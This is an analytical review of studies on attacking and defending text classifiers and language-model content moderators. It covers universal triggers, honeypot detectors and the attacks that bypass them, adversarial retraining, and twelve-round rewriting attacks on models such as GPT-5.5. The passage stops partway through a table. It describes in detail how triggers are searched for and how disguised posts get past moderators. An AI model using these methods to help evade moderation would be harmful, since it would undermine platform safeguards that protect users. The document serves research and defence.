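Software can easily catch a phrase like "zoning tapping fiennes", even if no one has seen it before, because its words appear an average of 14 times in the review dataset, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), Song, Yu and colleagues aimed to find triggers that such a check would miss.

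The search used a text generator trained on a large collection of English, rather than choosing words one by one. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. The search adjusted the numbers, within limits that kept the output readable, until the phrase misled the classifier. It ran from 256 starting points, and the final trigger was selected by weighing its effect on the classifier against how natural it was, as scored by GPT-2, an early language model.

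One result was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", which is strange but looks like a sentence. The table compares the new triggers with those from the 2019 search, all eight words long.

| Texts | Accuracy with no trigger | With a natural-looking trigger | With a trigger from the 2019 search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.0% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Negative reviews | 82.6% | 8.6% | 2.9% |
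| Entailment pairs | 89.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Neutral pairs | 86.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Contradiction pairs | 79.8% | 26.8% | 23.0% |

The more natural triggers were therefore a little less effective. To check that they were more natural, Song and colleagues showed 450 pairs of triggers, one from each method, to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Five people judged each pair. They found the new trigger more natural 78% of the time and the older one 11%, and were unsure about the rest. When the triggers were attached to a review or other text, workers chose the new one 61% of the time.

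The workers also judged 675 texts individually. They called 44% of the texts with new triggers natural, compared with 23% of those with older triggers and 83% of the unaltered texts. The new triggers therefore improved on the older gibberish, but they still didn't fool most readers. Two online grammar checkers also found somewhat fewer errors in the new triggers.

Song and colleagues tested transfer more widely than the 2019 study had. Triggers found on an LSTM lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 points on negative ones. Triggers transferred between LSTMs trained on two different collections of film reviews lowered accuracy by 18 to 34 points. The eight-word triggers in the table had lowered their original model's accuracy by 62 and 74 points, so transferred triggers kept some of their effect, but usually not most of it.

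Natural wording would help a trigger get past software that searches for rare words or broken grammar, but would do little to get it past a human reviewer. A platform could still block the string once it was known, although it would have to be more careful not to remove innocent posts that contain it.

### Unfair clauses in terms of service

*Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (Xu, Broda and colleagues, 2022) may be the published test closest to moderation. It targeted a model that warns consumers about unfair clauses in terms of service. Like a platform's classifier, the model looks for a minority of bad texts whose writers want them to pass. Such a tool gives companies a reason to write clauses that the model labels fair.

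The data came from 100 contracts of online platforms, with 20,417 clauses. Legal experts had labelled each clause, and about one in ten was unfair. Xu and colleagues trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, on 40 of the contracts. They searched for triggers on another 40 and tested them on the remaining 20. Accuracy on unfair clauses then fell as follows, from a starting point of 80.1%:

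| Length of trigger | At the beginning | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 56.7% | 59.9% | 60.2% |
| 5 tokens | 31.4% | 43.6% | 43.1% |
| 8 tokens | 12.8% | 16.9% | 19.2% |

The paper gives the starting figure once as an F1 score and elsewhere as accuracy, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Longer triggers clearly did more harm, and triggers were most effective at the beginning of the clause. Many triggers consisted of courtroom words, such as "witness" and "testify", which suit a legal document but have little to do with the clauses.

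Triggers also made the model flag fair clauses as unfair. Adding eight tokens to the beginning of fair clauses reduced accuracy on them from 97.7% to 9.0%. On a social platform, someone could get harmless posts removed by persuading other users to copy a similar trigger into them.

#### Triggers from the training data alone

Xu and colleagues then tried to make a trigger without using the model. They used two measures to rank the words in the training clauses by how closely they were tied to the label "fair", and inserted the top eight from each ranking into unfair clauses. Plain PMI gives high scores to rare words that happen to appear only in fair clauses, and its top eight lowered accuracy from 80% to about 76%. The second measure gives more weight to common words. Its top eight, which included "information" and "payment", lowered accuracy to about 60%.

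The four-point drop is a rough control. It suggests that inserting any eight words into a clause does little damage, and that the choice of common, "fair" words caused most of the 20-point drop. But the gradient search got down to between 13% and 19% with eight tokens. Simple word counts therefore recovered perhaps a third of the effect, so the shortcuts that counting can find explain only part of this model's weakness.

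An attacker who obtains a company's training data could use this method without querying the model. Someone who can guess what the data looks like could also do this, to a lesser extent.

#### What 19 readers noticed

The researchers then asked nineteen of their acquaintances to spot the triggers. Each question showed four sentences from a contract, and participants had to pick the altered one. The researchers recorded the answers and how long people took, reasoning that a less natural trigger would be quicker to find.

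Many of the original triggers contained fragments of words or special symbols from the model's vocabulary. Readers spotted these more easily, and some told the researchers that apparent spelling mistakes stood out in a legal text. When the search could use only whole words, readers took longer to find the triggers and missed more of them. This restriction weakened the attack only slightly. The eight-token trigger at the beginning reduced accuracy to 13.9%, compared with 12.8% without the restriction. The eight words from the training data were easier to detect than the whole-word triggers but harder than the original ones.

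Nineteen acquaintances are too few for precise estimates, and Xu and colleagues describe the test as a first exploration. The participants also knew that something was wrong with one of the sentences. Someone scrolling through terms of service or a comment section has no such warning and would presumably notice less.

### Do the results hold on newer models?

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) replicated the 2019 search on the same film reviews and sentence pairs, and the search again did well. A three-word trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%. The paper shows that other people can repeat the original result, but it does not name any newer model that it attacked, so it leaves open whether later models share the weakness.

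The 8.6% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because Arockiaraj and colleagues let the search use sentiment words. It found "sucks lifeless lifeless", and a review that opens this way has arguably become negative. Just writing "bad bad bad" in front of the reviews lowered accuracy to 37.8%.

The paper's most useful result comes from a baseline that drew words at random and kept those that raised the model's error most, without using gradients. On positive reviews, this reduced accuracy to 11.3%, nearly as low as the gradient search did. On negative reviews, it reduced accuracy to 20.3%, compared with 9.3% for the gradient search. Random search needs only the model's scores, so hiding the gradients would not have offered much protection, at least for these older models.

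Evidence about newer models comes from other studies and is mixed. Classifiers built on BERT and its relatives are vulnerable, as the contract study found. Singla and colleagues also attacked ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on a task where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Adding three words reduced its accuracy from 95% to 45% for one label and from 80.9% to 61.6% for the other. Singla and colleagues write that accuracy fell by over 70% for both labels, but their table does not support this.

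The 2019 search did much worse on small language models that classify by answering a prompt. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation* (Soor, Ghosh and Sur, 2025) tested three of them, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. With no worked examples in the prompt, a four-token string from the 2019 method changed the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B, the model used in the search, by at most three percentage points on any of five tasks. A newer gradient search lowered it by 6 to 28 points.

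This test was harder than the original because one string had to work on sentiment, inference, paraphrases and two kinds of question at once, whereas the 2019 researchers searched separately for each task and target label. The small changes therefore don't prove that Qwen2-1.5B would have resisted a trigger made for one task.

Transfer to the other two models varied widely. The string from the newer search lowered Phi-1.5's accuracy by 45 points on paraphrases but by only one point on each of the two question tasks. Strings of four, six and ten tokens all caused exactly the same 45-point loss, so they may have made the model give the same answer to every input. Soor and colleagues write that worked examples in the prompt weaken the attack. Some of their transfer results support this, but on Qwen2-1.5B losses were larger with four examples than with none.

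How a developer turns a language model into a classifier also seems to affect its vulnerability to triggers. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022), a separate group, Xu, Chen and colleagues, searched for triggers on pre-trained models that had not yet been adapted to a task. The triggers misled classifiers that treat the task as a prompt to complete, but not classifiers fine-tuned in the conventional way. This need not conflict with the contract study, where the attackers had the finished classifier and not only the public model beneath it. A platform that fine-tunes a public model may gain some protection by keeping the finished version private.

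*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) found that strings meant to make larger chat models answer harmful requests transferred inconsistently from one model to another. Still, a fixed string can be effective against a current commercial model when the attacker builds it for that model. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) report in *FlipJev* that one suffix per dataset flipped the model's classification of 43% of unseen documents, on a model that developers use for classification and safety checks.

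## Two defences under test: honeypots and adversarial training

A trigger search finds shortcuts that a classifier has already learned, and a defender can exploit this in two ways. The defender can plant an extra shortcut, called a trapdoor or honeypot, so that attackers find it and reveal themselves. The defender can also use adversarial training, which means attacking the classifier first and then retraining it on the attacked texts with their correct labels.

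Researchers have tested honeypots directly against universal triggers, but hardly at all on moderation. They have tested adversarial training on toxicity classifiers, but the main studies used attacks tailored to each message, so they provide only indirect evidence about universal triggers.

### How DARCY sets its traps

The honeypot idea came from image recognition. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) describes an image classifier that its designers trained to react to patterns they chose. They recorded the activity that each pattern caused inside the network, and treated any later image that caused similar activity as a likely attack. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) reduced the baseline version's detection rate to 0%, and the designers then amended it.

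Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, adapted the honeypot defence from *Gotta Catch 'Em All* to text. Their system, DARCY, targets triggers found by the 2019 gradient search and works in three steps.

1. Choose the trapdoor words. For each label, the defender picks one or more words that the classifier will learn to associate with it. A word that contradicts the label, such as "awful" for "positive", is hard to teach. DARCY therefore tries out candidates on a briefly trained model and keeps those that move texts furthest from the other labels.
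2. Train the classifier on them. In the paper's example, "queen gambit" is the trapdoor for "positive". The defender copies some of the negative reviews, adds "queen gambit" to each copy and labels it "positive". The classifier then trains on the originals and the copies together. Copying 10–15% of the reviews is usually enough.
3. Train a detector. A second, smaller network reads the numbers in the classifier's last layer and estimates the probability that the text contains a trigger. Searching for the exact words "queen gambit" would miss some attacks, because the attacker's search may settle on words with similar vectors.

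The second step minimises a combined loss:

total loss = loss on the original texts + γ × loss on the trapdoor texts

A larger γ makes the classifier learn the trapdoors more strongly. The trapdoors greatly lower the loss that a trigger search minimises, so the search tends to end at one of them.

On a platform, the trapdoor would make an abusive comment look harmless. The platform would in effect install a universal trigger in its own classifier and rely on the detector to catch anyone who used it.

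### Detection and false alarms

Le and colleagues tested DARCY on three kinds of classifier: an RNN, which reads a text word by word, a CNN, which looks for short phrases, and BERT. Two of the four datasets contained film reviews, one contained sentences labelled subjective or objective, and one contained news stories sorted by topic. The defender planted five trapdoors for each label, and the attacker did not know about them. In the table, the first figure is DARCY's detection rate on texts with a trigger, and the second is the share of ordinary texts that it wrongly flagged.

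| Dataset | RNN | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 99.5% / 1.0% | 100% / 1.1% | 100% / 4.0% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 100% / 0.8% | 99.3% / 2.4% | 100% / 1.6% |
| Subjectivity | 96.0% / 1.2% | 100% / 1.5% | 100% / 6.2% |
| AG News | 99.8% / 6.8% | 100% / 11.0% | 95.4% / 0.1% |

The detection rates are excellent, but false alarms are a bigger problem than the paper suggests. It reports an average false-alarm rate below 1%, but the figures in this table average about 3%. Suppose 100 of a million comments contain a trigger. A detector that catches all of them and wrongly flags 3% of the rest would produce 100 correct alarms and about 30,000 false ones. A platform would need further evidence before acting, such as the same odd words appearing in many flagged comments.

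DARCY changed the classifiers' F1 scores on ordinary text by less than two points in either direction. On a single graphics card, choosing five trapdoors per label took 14 seconds for film reviews and 96 seconds for news. Training the detector took 2 seconds for film reviews and 69 seconds for news. The defender also has to train the classifier with the trapdoors in place, which would take much longer for a large model.

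Le and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, in which defenders attack their own classifier several times and train a detector on the triggers they find. It did nearly as well as DARCY on most datasets, but on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank it caught only 37% to 68% of the attacked texts. They think this dataset contains too many shortcuts for a few searches to find them all. A trap avoids this problem because the defender chooses which triggers an attacker's search will find.

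The study's closest test to moderation was a small one on fake news. A CNN trained on about 4,000 articles told real news from fake with 75% accuracy. Adding a fixed three-token trigger to the end of each article cut its accuracy to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news. With three trapdoors, DARCY detected up to 99% of these attacks.

### Attackers who expect a trap

Le and colleagues also tested DARCY against more careful attackers. One ignored the words that the search ranked highest, because they were the most likely to be traps. With one trapdoor per label, DARCY's detection rate fell as low as 1.6%, for BERT on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. With five, it stayed between 71.5% and 100%. Another attacker knew about the traps and built an imitation of the detector to practise on. This defeated a single trapdoor almost completely, but ten or more kept detection above 98%. When the attacker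 could consult the real detector, detection fell sharply regardless of the number of trapdoors.

In 2024 a separate group, Peng, He and colleagues, published an attack designed to bypass DARCY. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* compares their triggers with those from the 2019 search, again with five trapdoors per label. The table shows the share of attacked texts that DARCY detected, first with the old triggers and then with the new ones.

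| Dataset | RNN | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 100% → 36.1% | 99.5% → 1.7% | 91.7% → 49.8% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 94.3% → 53.5% | 100% → 8.2% | 89.4% → 100% |
| Subjectivity | 94.0% → 48.5% | 99.8% → 9.2% | 85.0% → 57.6% |
| AG News | 100% → 28.6% | 100% → 6.4% | 91.1% → 32.4% |

Only BERT's detector on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank appeared to succeed, but it also flagged every ordinary text, so it failed too. On the same dataset, the RNN's detector flagged 51% of ordinary texts, so its 53.5% detection rate is barely better than guessing.

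The new triggers still misled the classifiers. On Movie Reviews, the CNN's accuracy fell from 75.5% to 0.7%. BERT's accuracy on news stories fell less, from 88.0% to 62.7%. The attack assumes more access to the defence than an ordinary user has, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast of what would happen on a platform.

Peng and colleagues' results with the old triggers are also worrying, since they serve as an outside check on DARCY. Detection was again high, but the false-alarm rate exceeded 7% in eleven of the twelve combinations and reached 41% in one. In the original study, it exceeded 7% in only one of the twelve. The set-ups may have differed, but anyone planning to use DARCY should probably not count on the original study's lower false-alarm rates.

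Planting more traps can make a classifier less accurate on ordinary text. Le and colleagues had suggested 30 traps per label to protect a CNN from the most careful attackers they tested, excluding those with access to the detector. Peng and colleagues found that 50 traps lowered a CNN's accuracy on ordinary text by about 35%.

An attacker can also miss the traps more simply, by searching on a different model. If the attacker copies a classifier by training a new model on its outputs, the copy can inherit the trapdoors, and Le and colleagues found that this happened to some degree on three of their four datasets. But an attacker who starts from a public model and never queries the platform has no reason to find the trapdoors, and neither does a user who guesses that a friendly word might help. DARCY can detect one family of searches, but it leaves the classifier's original shortcuts in place.

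### Retraining on attacked texts

Adversarial training does try to change the classifier. The defender trains it as usual, attacks it, adds the attacked texts to the training data with their correct labels and trains it again. In symbols, the classifier f should minimise

E<sub>(x, y)</sub> [ L(y, f(x)) + λ L(y, f(x′)) ]

where y is the correct label for text x, x′ is the attacked version, L is again the loss and λ sets how much the attacked versions count. Unlike the attacker's formula, this one uses the right label, so training pushes the model in the opposite direction.

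Suppose a training set has equal numbers of harmless and violating posts, and "picnic" appears in 100 harmless posts and 5 violating ones. A classifier could learn to treat "picnic" as a sign that a post is harmless. If the defender adds the word to 95 more violating posts, it appears equally often with both labels, so the word alone no longer predicts the label. If the defender adds it to 1,000 more, it becomes a sign of a violation, and the classifier may start flagging harmless posts that mention picnics. Adding the word to harmless posts as well would keep the balance.

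If the old trigger no longer works after adversarial training, the defender may have fixed only that string, which a blocklist could also have done. Stronger evidence of a repair is that new triggers, found by searching the retrained classifier, also fail. This suggests that the training has dealt with the whole family of triggers, or even with the shortcuts behind it.

Arockiaraj and colleagues used adversarial training against universal triggers in their film-review study. They generated new triggers after each round of training and added them to the data for the next round. Accuracy under attack rose from 12% to 48%, but the triggers remained very effective. Random guessing between the two labels would score about 50%, and the original model had scored about 90% on reviews without a trigger.

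Peng and colleagues tested their 2024 attack on models trained with a related method, which adds small, deliberately harmful changes to the word vectors during training instead of adding new texts. Across three versions of the method, accuracy under attack on the subjectivity dataset rose from 8% to between 56% and 66% for the RNN, and from 12% to between 30% and 48% for the CNN. For BERT it fell from 49% to about 43%. The BERT result is more relevant to moderation than the gains in the older networks, because many moderation classifiers start from BERT.

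### Amazon's toxicity classifiers

*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, by Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (2024), is the best-known industry study of adversarial training for toxicity detection. It is now mainly of historical interest because its models were small models related to BERT. The team trained three classifiers. One classified Wikipedia discussion comments as toxic or not, another chose among six labels for them, such as "insult" and "threat", and the third sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neither.

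The attack was per-message: for each toxic text, a program looked for the words that most affected the verdict and replaced them with synonyms or altered spellings until the classifier labelled the text harmless. The attack success rate is the share of toxic texts flagged before the attack that the classifier labelled harmless after it.

| Classifier | Attack success before retraining | Attack success after | F1 on unaltered text before | F1 on unaltered text after |
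|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, toxic or not | 99.3% | 60.3% | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| Comments, six labels | 98.8% | 71.7% | 0.587 | 0.594 |
| Tweets, three labels | 72.2% | 11.2% | 0.730 | 0.738 |

Retraining worked well on tweets but only moderately on comments, without reducing accuracy on unaltered text. The attack success rate makes the comment classifiers look better than they were because it excludes toxic texts they missed even without the attack. The first classifier flagged about 60% of unaltered toxic comments. The attack would have reduced that to under 1%, and retraining would have raised it to roughly 25%.

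The researchers also retrained the tweet classifier on five other attacks, then tested it on their own, which was not used in this training. Their attack succeeded only 6.1% of the time, less often than after training on the attack itself. This is encouraging evidence that retraining can protect against more than the exact attacks it includes. But their attack was similar to the other five, since all six relied on synonyms and misspellings and none added a fixed string. The broader training also lowered F1 on unaltered tweets from 0.730 to 0.685, and recall from 0.71 to 0.64.

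Some of the attacks counted as successful are doubtful, because the edit may have made the text inoffensive. In one example, the program replaced a swear word in a complaint about a band's tour with "lousy", and the classifier no longer labelled the tweet offensive. Many readers would also consider the new version inoffensive. Adversarial training would still add it to the training data as an offensive tweet, which teaches the model to flag ordinary grumbling. The same labelling problem arose with triggers that reverse a sentence's meaning, but here it affects the defence as well as the attack.

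### Switching off part of the model

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, compared adversarial training with a repair that needs no retraining. They trained BERT and a close relative, RoBERTa, on each of two datasets. These were a Jigsaw collection of comments written by people and ToxiGen, a set of statements that the language model GPT-3 generated about 13 minority groups. On test sets with equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts, the four classifiers were right 78% to 86% of the time.

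This was also a per-message attack. It used white-box access to replace words in each text and try to change the verdict. It succeeded on 33% of the texts for RoBERTa on Jigsaw comments and on 61% to 69% for the other three classifiers. The paper reports that the attack reduced accuracy to almost zero, but it measures accuracy on the texts where the attack had worked, which makes that result almost inevitable.

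The repair relies on attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which other words it uses when processing each word. The versions of BERT and RoBERTa used have 144 heads each. Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched the heads off one at a time and noted when this improved the model's performance on attacked texts. They then permanently switched off the two heads whose removal helped most.

In the table, the first figure is accuracy on unaltered text and the second is accuracy on texts where the attack had succeeded. The two middle columns show forms of adversarial training.

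| Classifier | No defence | Harmful changes to word vectors | Attacked texts added | Two heads switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9% / 0.0% | 95.0% / 42.7% | 88.7% / 65.8% | 94.7% / 66.0% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5% / 0.0% | 94.9% / 69.0% | 83.6% / 59.1% | 93.9% / 73.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3% / 0.2% | 83.2% / 35.0% | 82.9% / 45.3% | 81.4% / 29.1% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2% / 0.0% | 86.9% / 38.7% | 86.5% / 58.9% | 85.5% / 29.8% |

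Adding attacked texts to the training data was the best defence on ToxiGen and did not reduce accuracy on unaltered text. On Jigsaw it lowered that accuracy by 6 to 11 points. Only 7.9% of the Jigsaw test comments were toxic, so a program that labelled every comment harmless would have scored 92%, higher than either classifier after this retraining. Training with changed word vectors was unstable on Jigsaw, where one more pass through the data cut BERT's accuracy on attacked texts from 43% to 11%, and RoBERTa's from 69% to 12%. The table gives the best pass in each case.

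#### Which mistakes did the repair correct?

Switching off two heads looks like the best choice for Jigsaw comments, but it probably isn't for a platform worried about evasion. The attack made toxic texts look harmless and harmless texts look toxic. Of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments the researchers attacked, only 583 were toxic. The attack succeeded 5,026 times against BERT, so at least 4,443 of the successes (88%) were harmless comments that now looked toxic. Any change that made the classifier more lenient would correct many of them.

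The study includes a test that can separate the two kinds of mistake. Furniturewala and Zubiaga varied the share of toxic texts and measured the effect of switching off the two heads each time. These are the results for RoBERTa on Jigsaw, in percentage points:

| Share of toxic texts | Accuracy gained on attacked texts | Accuracy lost on unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.1 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 67.6 | 10.9 |
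| 50% | 48.6 | 19.5 |
| 70% | 29.6 | 27.9 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 36.9 |

Both columns follow nearly straight lines. Extending them to 100% gives an estimated gain of about zero and an estimated loss of about 41 points for toxic texts alone. The repaired classifier would catch almost none of the disguised abuse and would miss about 41 more of every 100 undisguised toxic comments. For BERT on Jigsaw, the same calculation gives no gain and a loss of about 21 points.

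Furniturewala and Zubiaga say these results confirm that the heads specialise in detecting toxic text. That seems right, and is a good reason not to switch them off. On ToxiGen the repair did help with disguised abuse, recovering roughly 13 of every 100 texts for BERT and 40 for RoBERTa, with little loss on unaltered texts. The adversarial-training figures for Jigsaw should be read with similar caution, because the attacked texts there were also mostly harmless.

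#### Whose posts stayed misjudged

Before the repair, the classifiers got almost every successfully attacked text wrong, whichever group it mentioned, but afterwards accuracy differed between groups. For BERT on Jigsaw, switching off two heads raised accuracy on attacked comments by 67 points overall, but by only 50 points for comments mentioning Black people and 58 for those mentioning white people. Given the mix of texts, most of the remaining errors were probably harmless comments that the classifier still labelled toxic. Accuracy rose by 90 points or more for comments mentioning Hindus or people with intellectual disabilities, but each of these groups had fewer than 30 attacked comments.

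On ToxiGen, gains were largest for statements about Native Americans, at 41 to 43 points. They were as small as 10 points for statements about Chinese people, and also small for those about people with mental or physical disabilities. These figures are rough because each group had about 50 attacked texts on average. They suggest that a platform should check a repair separately for each group, since an average can hide groups for which the repair barely helped.

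#### Transfer to Llama Guard 2

Furniturewala and Zubiaga then gave the altered texts to Llama Guard 2, Meta's 8-billion-parameter safety model, which labels text "safe" or "unsafe". They counted a transfer when it classified the original correctly and the altered version wrongly. This happened for 14.6% of ToxiGen texts altered to fool BERT and 8.3% of those altered to fool RoBERTa. They call this negligible, but among toxic texts, the ones that matter for evasion, the rates were 42% and 31%.

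Transfer was lower for Jigsaw comments, at 2% to 3% overall. Llama Guard 2 was a poor test for these comments because its policy does not cover ordinary rudeness and it caught only about 6.5% of the toxic ones to begin with.

Direct attacks on Llama Guard 2, with access to its internals, succeeded on 80% of 2,000 ToxiGen texts. The model had classified only about 69% of ToxiGen texts correctly before the attack, so the 80% probably includes some texts it already had wrong. Switching off one of its 1,024 attention heads raised accuracy on attacked texts from 3% to 41%. Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not measure how much unaltered abuse the model would miss with that head off.

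## Tests of language-model moderators, 2025–2026

Most of the classifiers in the honeypot and retraining studies were small models trained on labelled examples. Large language models can interpret far more slang, irony and wordplay, which may help them detect disguises that fool a small classifier. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that leading models catch more than half of the disguised posts that got past real platforms, but that an attacker who keeps revising a disguise usually gets past them.

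These tests mostly concern reusable evasion patterns. There is less evidence on fixed strings, mostly from models that guard chatbots. The most detailed test, *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), attacked thirteen models over twelve rounds of rewriting.

### Posts that had already escaped a platform

Jian and colleagues at Alibaba began with 5,002 Chinese posts from shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Each post had escaped the platform's moderation, and a user had later reported it. A language model picked out posts that showed signs of deliberate evasion. Professional moderators then recorded what each post meant and how its writer had disguised it. The posts fall into five categories of about 1,000 each: advertising that draws users to outside contacts, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam.

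These disguises are better starting material than invented examples because real people wrote them and they worked. However, the collection includes only evasions that users reported. The researchers also removed the timestamps to protect privacy, so the data cannot be used to measure how long an evasion lasted before someone reported it or how long the platform took to respond.

Software then sorted posts with similar meanings into 47 broad groups, which the researchers divided into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts. The limit of 25 stops a few very common patterns from dominating the results, but it also means that some clusters are closely related. The 42 clusters of abusive posts, for example, come from only three broad groups.

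### Scoring a pattern instead of a message

Jian and colleagues wanted to know whether one way of disguising posts works across a whole cluster, because users could share it with each other. A per-message attack would have shown only that each post has some disguise that works.

In each round, a language model rewrites every post in the cluster by following one shared set of instructions. The moderator under test judges the rewritten posts, and another model checks whether the harmful meaning is still recognisable. The system then revises the instructions, and keeps the revision only if it raises the cluster's score:

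Score(s; X) = (1/|X|) Σ<sub>x∈X</sub> b<sub>x</sub> · c<sub>x</sub>

Here s is the set of instructions, X is the cluster and |X| is the number of posts in it. For each post x, b<sub>x</sub> is 1 if the rewritten version gets past the moderator and 0 if it doesn't, while c<sub>x</sub> is a rating from 0 to 1 of how recognisable the harmful meaning remains. Multiplying the two prevents a set of instructions from scoring well by simply removing the harmful meaning. For example, a gambling advertisement rewritten as a remark about the weather would get past any moderator, but it scores 0 because it no longer advertises gambling.

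The attack success rate is the share of posts that get past the moderator with a c<sub>x</sub> of at least 0.5. Suppose a cluster has four posts, three of which get through with ratings of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, while the moderator blocks the fourth. The score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0) / 4, or about 0.44, and the success rate is 50%.

Some features of the test favour the attacker. The moderator gives a reason with each verdict, which the system uses to revise the instructions, whereas a social media user typically learns much less. A cluster of 25 posts also needs 325 verdicts, counting the initial attempt and twelve rounds, and a platform would probably soon suspend an account that submitted hundreds of violating posts. However, the researchers told each moderator which category of violation to look for, which should have made violations easier to detect.

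*EvoHarmBench* also measures the final success rate on the same posts that guided the search. Unlike the 2019 trigger study, it does not test on new posts from the same cluster, so it is unclear how well each set of instructions would work on new messages.

### Seven leading models after twelve rounds

For comparison, the researchers gave the original posts to seven leading models. The table shows the share of posts each model missed before rewriting and the attack success rate after twelve rounds.

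| Moderator | Original posts missed | Attack success after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

Before the posts were rewritten, the models caught about 62% of those the platforms had missed. This doesn't prove that the models are better moderators than the platforms' systems, because the benchmark contains no harmless posts, so a model that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Several of the companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

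The average rise of 42 points combines the effect of rewriting a post at all with the effect of learning from the moderator's response. Success rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off, so an attacker would not need all twelve rounds to get most of the increase.

Across the seven models, attacks succeeded on average 91.7% of the time for pornography and 89.8% for gambling and fraud, but 62.5% for abuse. GPT-5.5 was the best of the seven on abuse, where attacks succeeded 46.8% of the time, and the worst on gambling and fraud, where they succeeded 97.7% of the time. A platform that chose a moderator by its overall score could therefore end up with one that does poorly on the platform's most common problem.

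Average success exceeded 80% in 139 of the 229 clusters. Jian and colleagues' list of the ten weakest clusters includes one of social media advertising in which the models caught every original post but missed 94.2% of the rewritten ones. The list needs some caution because it puts success at no more than 88.0% for any pornography cluster, which cannot be right if the average for all of them is 91.7%.

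The instructions to the moderators probably affected the results too. The researchers told each model to either block a post or let it through, and to let it through if the evidence was insufficient. Jian and colleagues argue that this leniency cannot explain the rise, because the same instructions applied before and after rewriting. It could still have made the rise larger, since rewriting disguises a post by making the evidence look weak. A platform could also send doubtful posts to a human reviewer, which the test did not allow.

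### Would people still understand the posts?

The success rate depends on an automatic check of whether the rewritten post keeps its harmful meaning. The checking model is also given the original post, a clue to the meaning that ordinary readers don't have.

To test the automatic check, people judged 438 rewritten posts that had got past one of the thirteen moderators. They found harmful meaning in 84% of the posts the check had counted as successes (228 of 272) and in 77% of those it had rejected (128 of 166). The check therefore did little to separate posts whose harmful meaning was still readable from those where it wasn't.

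Jian and colleagues' figures don't fully support their view that their success rates are a conservative lower bound. They hold this view because the check rejected so many posts that people still considered harmful. But if people would accept 84% of the counted successes, the average falls from 80.3% to about 67%. The other 19.7% of posts were either blocked or rejected by the check. Even if the check had rejected all of them, adding back the 77% that people would still consider harmful would raise the total to only about 82%. On these assumptions, the true average is between 67% and 82%, so the reported 80.3% is near the top of that range.

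### Practising on one model to attack another

To measure transfer, the researchers took 1,000 final rewrites aimed at each of three models and tested them unchanged on the other two.

| Moderator | Original posts missed | Success of rewrites aimed at another model | Success of rewrites aimed at this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 48.7–52.8% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 50.3–52.5% | 73.2% |
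| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 52.9–55.4% | 73.0% |

Rewriting posts against one model raised another model's miss rate by 14 to 21 percentage points, compared with 36 to 41 points when the posts were rewritten against that model itself, so roughly 40% to 50% of the increase transferred. Jian and colleagues calculate that the attacks kept 66% to 73% of their success, but that figure includes posts the models missed even without rewriting, about a third of the total for each model.

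Transfer on that scale is still useful to an attacker, but platforms might limit it by requiring two models to approve each post. In the transfer sample, rewrites aimed at GPT-5.5 evaded it 76.6% of the time and evaded Claude 50.3% of the time, so requiring approval from both would have let through at most 50.3% of them. This would also block more harmless posts, and an attacker who learned about the second model could search for rewrites that evade both.

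The attack's success also depended heavily on which model rewrote the posts. The main test used a DeepSeek model. When the researchers used Qwen3-32B instead, the success rate against Gemini fell from 73.0% to 39.9%, barely above the 37.1% of posts that Gemini missed without rewriting. With GPT-5.5 it was 12.3%, largely because GPT-5.5 refused, gave a warning or produced a harmless version for 79% of requests. The safety training of publicly available models may therefore hold back some attackers, but only if they can't easily switch to a more compliant model.

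If people can instruct a capable language model to apply a pattern, copying it becomes almost as easy as pasting a trigger, which could change how the pattern spreads. *EvoHarmBench* doesn't show whether anyone on the platforms was doing this, since the original posts came from people and the researchers' software wrote the later versions.

### Ordinary training data gave little protection

Jian and colleagues also tested the benchmark's three other models, all small, with and without extra training on 5,000 posts from a real platform, half of them harmful. Rewriting had an average success rate of 91.2% against these six versions. They don't report how many of the original posts these models missed, so rewriting may have added less to the success rate than it did for the leading models.

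| Model | Attack success before extra training | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
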